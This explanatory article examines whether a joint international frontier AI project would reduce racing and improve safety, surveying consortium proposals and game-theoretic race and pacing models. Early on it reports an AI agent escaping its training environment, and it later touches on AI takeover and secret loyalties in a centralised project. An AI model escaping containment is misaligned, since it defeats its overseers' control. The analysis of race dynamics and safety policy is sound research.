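# Would a joint frontier AI project reduce racing and improve safety?

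## The argument for one joint project and what it assumes

A joint frontier AI project is a proposed organisation through which several states or companies would build the most advanced artificial intelligence together instead of separately. Researchers, and occasionally the head of an AI company, have suggested versions of it since at least 2014, mostly because they hoped developers would take more care if they stopped competing. No such project exists as of December 2026, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on models of races, experiments, the current behaviour of AI companies, and the record of other industries and other shared ventures.

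"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Much of the expense comes from training runs, in which very large numbers of specialised chips run for months to train a single model. The need for so much computing power, or compute, keeps the number of developers small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that a single run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. As of December 2026, the leading developers are three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. A developer's lead is the number of months it is ahead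 of its nearest rival.

Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any person.

Developers of a new model work on making it safer as well as more capable. Safety work includes testing the model for dangerous abilities and trying to align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. This work takes time and money and can make the product less useful, a burden researchers call the alignment tax. Race pressure is the incentive to develop faster, or with less care, because a rival might finish first.

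Suppose two builders are each putting up a house, and the only buyer in town will take whichever is ready first. The foundations should cure for some weeks before they carry a full load, and that wait is the tax. A builder with no competitor would probably wait, but one who can see walls going up next door has a reason not to, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. The sale is the prize, which one gains and the other loses. If a hurried wall falls into a neighbour's garden, the neighbour bears part of the damage despite having no say in the schedule. That part is a hazard externality, and a builder who thinks only of the sale will ignore it.

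Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AGI has the same structure. Building it without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers willing to skip the safety work may finish first. Company leaders describe this pressure too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want all developers to accept shared limits on capability, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". This complaint is what one would expect if race pressure were real, though a company also has some interest in advertising its sacrifices.

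### The proposals

In the influential early book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that developers who collaborated would hurry less, invest more in safety, be less likely to fight, and share both their ideas about control and the eventual gains. OpenAI adopted part of this idea in its Charter, which cites concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) does not repeat the promise, as Desmarais noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026). Altman now expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts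 before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still talks about something closer to a merger. At Davos in January 2026, he described a long-held dream that the best minds would do the "final steps" together in an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory (remarks reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2026).

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the strictest detailed proposal, a consortium that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Member states would outlaw training above a compute threshold everywhere else, require cloud companies to block it, and control the trade in advanced chips. The suggested threshold, 10^24 operations, is about a twentieth of the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, so the ban would have covered training on the scale of products already on sale in 2023. Narrow systems,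 such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal. Inside one heavily guarded facility, researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) keeps the same cap and adds an emergency system, with regular drills, for halting development or withdrawing a released model. The proposals give little institutional detail about the consortium's members or their benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility.

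William MacAskill proposes a much more specific design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it has "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which each generation of AI systems speeds up research on the next. On this view, being able to stop work for even a few months would help the project a great deal. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip-making such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide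 most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is that other countries can secure most of the benefits of an international project with real influence over only a few decisions. That makes the plan easier for the US government to accept, but it also makes the plan depend heavily on those few decisions. Forethought describes the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

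Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". The nearest analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the US has first access to the result, though Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for overruns. Allies and companies could object or leave, but the US government would probably make the decisions. The partnership would begin with a pilot training run and grow if that went well. Governments would then bring in the remaining private and national projects, helped by a rule giving the partnership first or exclusive access to the best chips. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven properties, and ranks it first on five of them, including safety. It ranks second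 on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own, and Belfield says the field has no consensus on the question.

Many forms of cooperation fall short of a joint project. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, under which the three companies would still compete. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls for governments to let rival developers work together on safety while preserving the aims of competition law. Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that some versions of a "CERN for AI" would consolidate AI development and others would sit alongside existing developers. A shared laboratory that competes with OpenAI and Google adds another developer to the race, though it may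 have other benefits.

### The four claims

Supporters expect a joint project to weaken the incentive to neglect safety. Safety work slows a developer down, so when several developers compete for one prize, any that skips the work gains an advantage. Much of the danger also falls on people outside the company, which gives the company little reason to count it. A joint project would have no competitors to outpace, and its member states would bear far more of any disaster than a single firm does, so it should be more willing to accept the "alignment tax" of slower development. Rendall and colleagues add that the number of developers matters because of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer may determine the outcome even if all of them are responsible. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance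 that at least one would go ahead would be about 41%. Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed the 10% for a single, equally careful developer.

The claim that a joint project could slow down assumes that dangerous capabilities may arrive quickly, that safety research needs time to catch up, and that a developer can wait only as long as its lead allows. A company that is seven months ahead and pauses for a year would lose its lead to a rival that may not pause at all. A project with no close rival could wait until the safety work was done. Developing capabilities more slowly than possible for this reason is called pacing. MacAskill accepts an odd implication of this argument, which is that a project might move faster at first so that it can slow down later. Forethought's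 design calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to give the project a decisive lead. MacAskill concedes that this would speed up AI, but would gladly accept an earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start development.

Pooling resources is the most ordinary of the four arguments and the one that best fits the comparison with CERN. CERN's founders shared the cost of particle accelerators that universities and small countries could not afford alone. Frontier AI needs scarce researchers, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and no single country has all of them. Belfield points to lithography machines from the Netherlands, chip factories in Taiwan, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap power in Canada, France and Scandinavia. The think tank CFG wants a European CERN for AI with one hub for talent and one to five for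 compute. Separate developers also duplicate one another's work and keep results secret, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase the secrecy. On this argument, if one organisation held the people, machines and findings, the same resources would support more safety research, and a good technique would reach every frontier system at once.

Rival governments also have reason to race, steal the technology or even attack if they expect another country's AI to leave them permanently weaker. A share in the project would reduce what they stand to lose and so weaken all of these motives. Hausenloy and colleagues would distribute the consortium's discoveries among all member states. Under MacAskill's Forethought design, even countries that stay out would receive cheap access, some equity and a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty, provided they stopped training frontier models;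 countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. Belfield, who would exclude China, relies instead on reassuring adversaries that they have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because several governments and companies would first have to go along with it. An early precedent for these schemes is the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to meet some of the same obstacles.

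### What the claims assume

The most obvious assumption is that nearly all serious developers join. One capable state, company or secret program developing frontier AI outside the joint project is enough to bring race pressure back. Hausenloy and colleagues would hold outsiders back by limiting compute, which works only as long as advanced AI needs a great deal of it. They admit that better algorithms could make the limit less effective and suggest lowering it over time. Rendall and colleagues think algorithmic progress will probably make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Belfield's partnership would leave China outside at the start, so it could ease the race between the two powers only by having a lead so large that nobody worried about it.

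The argument also assumes that rivalry would not continue inside the joint project. The project would contain research teams that want their own approach chosen, perhaps several contracted companies with shareholders, and member governments that still compete in everything else. MacAskill does not assume that they will all keep to the agreement. In the Forethought design, half the data centres are in the United States, the leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches, and each founder holds part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These measures are meant to stop the US government from taking over the project once AGI exists. If members expect that kind of defection, they have a reason to prepare for it, and their preparations could look a lot like racing.

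Freedom to slow down would do little for safety unless the project's leaders could see the danger and were willing to stop. Seeing the danger is a scientific problem, and Hausenloy and colleagues observe that some capabilities of current models become evident only after release to millions of users. The leaders' willingness to stop is a political matter that depends on why governments created the project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI. Such a program might refuse even a brief pause, despite having no domestic competitor.

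Pooling raises a similar worry, since the chips and researchers a project gathers for safety work could equally be used to build models faster. The pooling claim assumes that a fair share of the new resources goes to safety. Hausenloy and colleagues write that into the consortium's mandate, which is to build models as safely as possible, not as soon as possible. The Forethought design puts the larger training runs first and relies on the project to use its lead well afterwards, which it may do. But a mandate is only treaty text, and the project would face pressure every year to show results to the governments funding it.

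Finally, a stake in the joint project deters a rival from racing only if the rival believes it will receive its share of the benefits. Members would contribute money, chips and talent early and receive most of the benefits late, when the country hosting the finished system might no longer need them. Belfield recounts that this happened to Britain and Canada, which gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, had no part in its decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war. Admitting more countries may not solve this. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that broad inclusion conflicts with security. They would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research, so the rest would have to trust those few to keep their promises.

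### The case against centralising

Forethought, which published MacAskill's plan, also published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper asks a narrower question, whether merging the western AGI efforts into one would be a good idea, and calls the answer "very unclear". Its tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. It accepts that western developers would race each other less, though perhaps not much less, since regulation could temper that race anyway and competition can reward safety when customers can recognise it or rivals scrutinise each other's systems. It also argues that a merger would probably intensify the race with China, because Beijing would speed up in response and try harder to steal the models. MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies with the likely alternatives and tentatively favours the coalition. The two positions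 are closer than they look, because a coalition gives other governments some leverage over the United States that they would not have in a merger under Washington.

Forethought's researchers lean against centralising mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more power than any one competitor does now, and it would lose the competitors who have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without rivals, it would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everybody else would have weaker tools. It would probably also grow close to the government. A small group could then more easily give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize permanent control. Designers can include checks and balances, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a government can repeal a policy more easily than it can create a competitor,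 and the researchers ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. No plan they had seen seemed nearly robust enough to them. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they acknowledge that the risks of an AI takeover might be high enough to outweigh those of concentrated power.

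## Models of races: how the number of rivals affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game to examine the idea that developers take more care when they have fewer rivals. Several later papers extend this model. Its percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The model is useful because it shows which features of a race make it dangerous, and whether a merger would change them.

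### How much safety a leader can afford

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winning team's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

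A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse that outcome is for the team than winning safely itself. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can, by dropping all its precautions, draw level with the strongest possible team taking every precaution.

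Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken by the runner-up, or complete safety if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e). Choosing less safety would add risk without any benefit, so the leader chooses the maximum. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

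For example, suppose a leader has capability 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader can set its safety as high as 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to do this. At enmity 1, the same leader could set its safety no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

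The average risk follows from the average lead. If n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, the gap between the best two averages μ/(n + 1). With μ and enmity both at 1, average safety is therefore 1/(n + 1) and average risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When enmity is lower than μ, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula needs an extra term to stop safety from exceeding 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it as

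risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For two teams with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, this comes to 1 − 0.667 + 0.083, or about 42%. The formula does not cover a single team, which has nobody to overtake it and simply chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, the average risks are:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |
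| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### What a merger changes

In this model, a merger can lower risk by leaving fewer rivals and by giving former rivals a shared stake, which lowers enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for both reasons.

Most of the reduction in risk from merging rivals comes when the last two teams merge. At enmity 1, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, and merging those two lowers it to zero. Halving the enmity among all five teams, without merging any, also lowers the risk to 67%. A partial merger therefore improves safety little just by reducing the number of teams.

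Which teams merge also matters. Under full information, only the gap between the top two teams affects the outcome. Suppose a merged team is as capable as its best member. If the third, fourth and fifth of five teams merge, the risk stays the same. If the top two merge, the third team becomes the runner-up, the average lead doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, and at enmity 1 the risk falls from 83% to 67%. On this logic, a merger of the leading American companies would reduce risk much more than one among companies further back, because the relevant gap would then be the one to the best Chinese developer.

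But enmity towards that developer might be higher than it was between the companies. If the gap and the enmity both doubled, the leader would have no more room for safety than before. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) similarly presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in the race for the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

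Bova and colleagues work out how much a shared stake alone could reduce risk by studying a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and regard donating it as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If two firms with enmity 1 pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk falls from 67% to about 45%. Each firm's expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, even though the winner gives away half the prize, because both firms are much less likely to end up with nothing.

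In the model, firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, and they seldom want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore it. A joint project that promised to divide its benefits would lower enmity in the same way, but its members would have the same reason to doubt the promise.

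### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about a rival can intensify a race, though one might expect it to calm the race, at least when the rival is weaker than feared. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's.

With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public. A team that knows nothing has little idea whether cutting corners would change the result, so it stays careful. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. When everything is public, two teams close in capability cut corners even if both are strong, and close pairs are more common than pairs of weak teams.

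Whether private or public knowledge is riskier depends on the parameters. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% when knowledge is private and 42% when it is public. Total ignorance is never the worse option, but it is hard to see how a government could keep AI companies from knowing how good they are.

Private knowledge also produces the one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, so that capability matters far more than corner-cutting, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. The exception appears where the risk is already small, so it is a weak argument for having more developers.

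In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score only raises the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". More decisive races are usually more dangerous. At zero decisiveness, winning is pure chance and nobody cuts corners. At very high decisiveness, the team with even the smallest advantage wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

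When the model used by Emery-Xu and colleagues includes luck, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that small advantages usually determine who wins. In their worked example, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. At that value, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety against an otherwise identical rival wins about 65% of the time instead of 50%. They expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. A larger training run using known methods arguably fits that description.

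The researchers illustrate private knowledge with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers use the satellite Sputnik to illustrate the danger of public knowledge, because the Americans saw from Sputnik that the Soviet Union was a close rival and sped up. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and a historian could explain them in other ways.

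A joint project could improve or worsen safety by showing outsiders how advanced it is. An outsider may stop cutting corners if it learns that it is hopelessly behind, but may cut more if it learns that it is only just behind.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

These models treat capability as a random draw, so they are little help in predicting what a merger does with the money and chips it combines. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but delays AGI's arrival.

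They then hold the industry's total resources fixed and increase the number of firms. Each firm puts a larger fraction of its smaller budget into speed, so the industry moves faster and does less safety work. This raises the chance that AGI proves catastrophic once built. Intuitively, a firm with no rivals will win the prize anyway, so hurrying only gets it the prize sooner. Each of ten equal firms has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it has much more to gain from being faster.

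The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI goes from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. That would explain why some company leaders warn about AI and keep building it, though the model can't be used to judge whether their warnings are sincere.

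The same critical number determines whether extra resources improve safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. When there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. This complicates the case for simply restricting compute. It is more favorable to a joint project that brings in new money, provided that the project has first reduced the number of competitors. MacAskill's plan for training runs three to ten times larger than usual would depend on that condition.

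The paper finds that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer improve welfare only in some environments, and whether they help or harm can depend on the number of firms. A public developer adds a competitor, but a government project that put safety ahead of speed could also make the private firms more cautious. A shared laboratory that leaves OpenAI and Google in business would therefore not necessarily make the race worse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that more labs make each one race harder, but finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them.

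### When forcing safety is needless or harmful

The models so far assume that teams calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate one another. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pairs of developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize, with smaller earnings along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. A careless one pays nothing and works v times as fast, but if it never takes precautions, it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. In each round, others may also notice its carelessness, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

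In a short race, the final prize is so large that the smaller earnings hardly matter, and the results depend on two thresholds. Two careless developers finish v times sooner than two safe ones but lose the prize with probability p. As a pair, they do better than two safe developers when v(1 − p) is more than 1, or equivalently when p is below 1 − 1/v.

Carelessness can spread well beyond that point, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose that half of a developer's opponents are safe and half are careless. A safe developer gets half the prize against safe opponents and nothing against careless ones. A careless developer gets the whole prize against safe opponents and half against careless ones, which is three times as much on average, before multiplying by v(1 − p). Its payoff is therefore 3v(1 − p) times the safe developer's, so safety spreads only when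 p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without enforcement. Between 33% and 78%, they become careless even though they would all be better off being careful, so enforcement helps. Below 33%, enforcement is harmful, because developers lose more from the delay than they gain from avoiding disasters. In very long races, where regular earnings matter more than a distant prize, Han and colleagues find conditions in which developers are too careful and should be encouraged to take risks. The pattern holds with more than two developers, and when one developer's setback also hurts the others.

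"Harmful" here refers to the developers' average payoff, and in a disaster they lose at most what they would have gained. That is a reasonable description of a failed product, but a poor one of the catastrophes that worry supporters of a joint project. If each developer also lost ten times its half of the prize in a disaster, the 33% threshold would fall to about 3% at the same speeds. It would fall further if the model counted people who were not in the race. The model still supports the more modest point that a safety rule can do more harm than good when the danger is small, and a joint project with the power to stop everyone could mistakenly impose such a rule on every developer.

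Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Almost nothing changes when every developer has the same number of connections, but carelessness becomes rarer under nearly all conditions when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. A regulator may then be able to influence the whole population through that small, well-connected minority. In an industry with a handful of prominent companies, rules for those companies might achieve some of what a merger would.

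### Where the results depend on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and the others stop. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, who also co-wrote the resource model, instead assumes that every developer has a product. A product with fewer restrictions is stronger, and a developer's chance of winning depends on its product's relative strength. If the least restricted product crosses some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses customers without making a catastrophe less likely, so in equilibrium all developers are equally reckless, at the level set by the one that values winning most.

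In Polborn's model too, a lone developer is safest, but the risk is highest with two developers and falls as more join. With many rivals, a developer gains little from a slightly stronger product, but it would lose just as much in a catastrophe as it would with few. For one set of inputs, in which each developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe and competition strongly favours the strongest product, Polborn's formula gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. Merging five developers into two would therefore raise the risk by about 10 percentage points, whereas it lowered the risk by 17 points in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

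Polborn's result holds only if a developer would gain no more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. It also assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium, although there is always another in which they are all as reckless as possible. Frontier companies sell competing products at the same time, as in Polborn's model, but if the first AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage, the single-winner model may be closer to what they expect. Nobody knows which model is right, so a government considering a partial merger should not count on having fewer rivals to improve safety.

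Emery-Xu and colleagues still assume a single winner, but in their model the loser can cause accidents too. In their simulations, risk rises as the loser's carelessness counts for more, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. For a joint project, this means a careless outsider could be dangerous even with almost no chance of finishing first.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress over time, which makes it possible for them to slow down together. Han and colleagues include a developer that begins safely and then copies its opponent's last move, but in short races this barely changes the outcome. When the prize is close and very large, there are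 few later rounds in which to punish a rival for cheating.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, and in that model a larger gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A hostile laggard that is far behind may be willing to gamble on a technology it has not learned to control, because playing safe would mean losing. This is nearly the opposite of the rule that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. It suggests that a project far ahead of a hostile country could become more careful itself while making that country less careful.

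In the Armstrong model, safety only lowers a team's score, and complete safety lowers it by 1 point. If complete safety lowered the score by k points instead, the leader could maintain safety of Δ/(ek), so halving k (the alignment tax) would do as much good as halving e (enmity). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies pay for their failures. If customers or courts made AI companies pay in the same way, k would shrink, leaving a smaller safety problem for a merger to solve.

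Finally, this analysis treats a merged team as a single decision-maker. A lone team in the Armstrong model chooses complete safety because it gains nothing from reaching AGI sooner, can always achieve complete safety, and makes no mistakes about how safe it is. A real project could be impatient or misjudge its own safety, so the zeros in the bottom row of the table are too optimistic.

The project's members might also fall out. If they did so late in the project, each could leave with the same research and perhaps a copy of the same model, and all of them would know it. The gap between them would be close to zero, so by the Δ/e rule whichever was ahead would take almost no safety precautions. That race might be worse than the one the merger ended. This is another reason to split the encrypted model weights among the founders, as MacAskill proposes.

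## Models of pace: how much slower a single decision-maker would go

The lone team in the Armstrong model loses nothing by waiting, but a real project would, because people want the benefits of AI and some will die before a delayed cure arrives. In another group of models, developers choose how fast to go, and slowing down improves safety but also has a downside. These models give a rough idea of how long a joint project would take if it had no competitors, and why it might still hurry.

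### A race of 18 months or a wait of 69

Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates because each generation of AI helps to build the next. In the baseline, a lab uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the period lasts 18 months.

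The danger is a loss of human control over AI. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up every month. The rest comes from training stronger models, and builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both. If F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge,

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S),

where h and k rise with capability. In the baseline, a year of safety research reduces the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. If a lab slows down, its researchers know more by the time each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer exposed to each model. The monthly dangers add up to a total, H, and the chance of a catastrophe during the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this chance at 75% for a full-speed takeoff, which makes H about 1.39. Three-quarters of that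 danger falls in the last three months.

Each lab wants to avoid a catastrophe, finish early and win a commercial prize. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals would therefore win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finished together.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by more than some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. For a single decision-maker, the hurdle is simply its impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. With three labs, each counts only a third of the harm its speed does to the group but keeps the full benefit of finishing sooner, so the hurdle triples to 0.75%. The chance to take the prize from the others adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3%. The results are as follows, with the 37 months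 worked out from Gan's formula for arrival dates:

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs that each count all the danger from their own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs whose speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

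A single merged lab would choose the same pace as under the common rule, because it would have no rival to take the prize from and no other lab to endanger. It would nearly stop capability research and would finish only because its compute kept doubling.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A merger removes both the prize and the hazard externality, but a more limited measure might reduce only one. For example, a profit-sharing pact would weaken the prize, and strict liability might make labs count more of the danger they create. It therefore matters how much the prize and the externality each contribute to racing.

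Removing the prize accounts for more of the improvement a common rule would bring if it is done before removing the externality. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for the remaining 39% of the improvement. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65%.

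The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize, so there is no clear way to say how much of the race is due to each force. In a milder case, where a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it goes first, 20% if it goes second, and 44% on average. The gap also shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

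Gan calculates only the 69. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of labs are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would make labs choose to spend half their compute this way.

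Gan's model estimates how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race this fast towards a danger this large, if the only other pressures were impatience and the externality. It does not measure how strong the contest actually is. Executives who think the danger is small would also race, and a merger would not change their minds. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to explain this pace without any prize.

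The long wait also depends on safety research remaining productive. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, so waiting 69 months would cut the danger of a given model by a factor of about 380. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, the later years of waiting would achieve much less. The common rule also maximises only the labs' own payoff. The best delay would be shorter if the rule counted customers, who would wait years for better AI, and longer if it counted the people outside the labs who would suffer in a catastrophe.

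### What labs could achieve without merging

In Gan's model, as in the Armstrong model, a partial merger helps less than a complete one. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, and going from two to one lowers it to 6%. With four or five labs, each would put all the compute it could into capability research, and the risk would be 81%.

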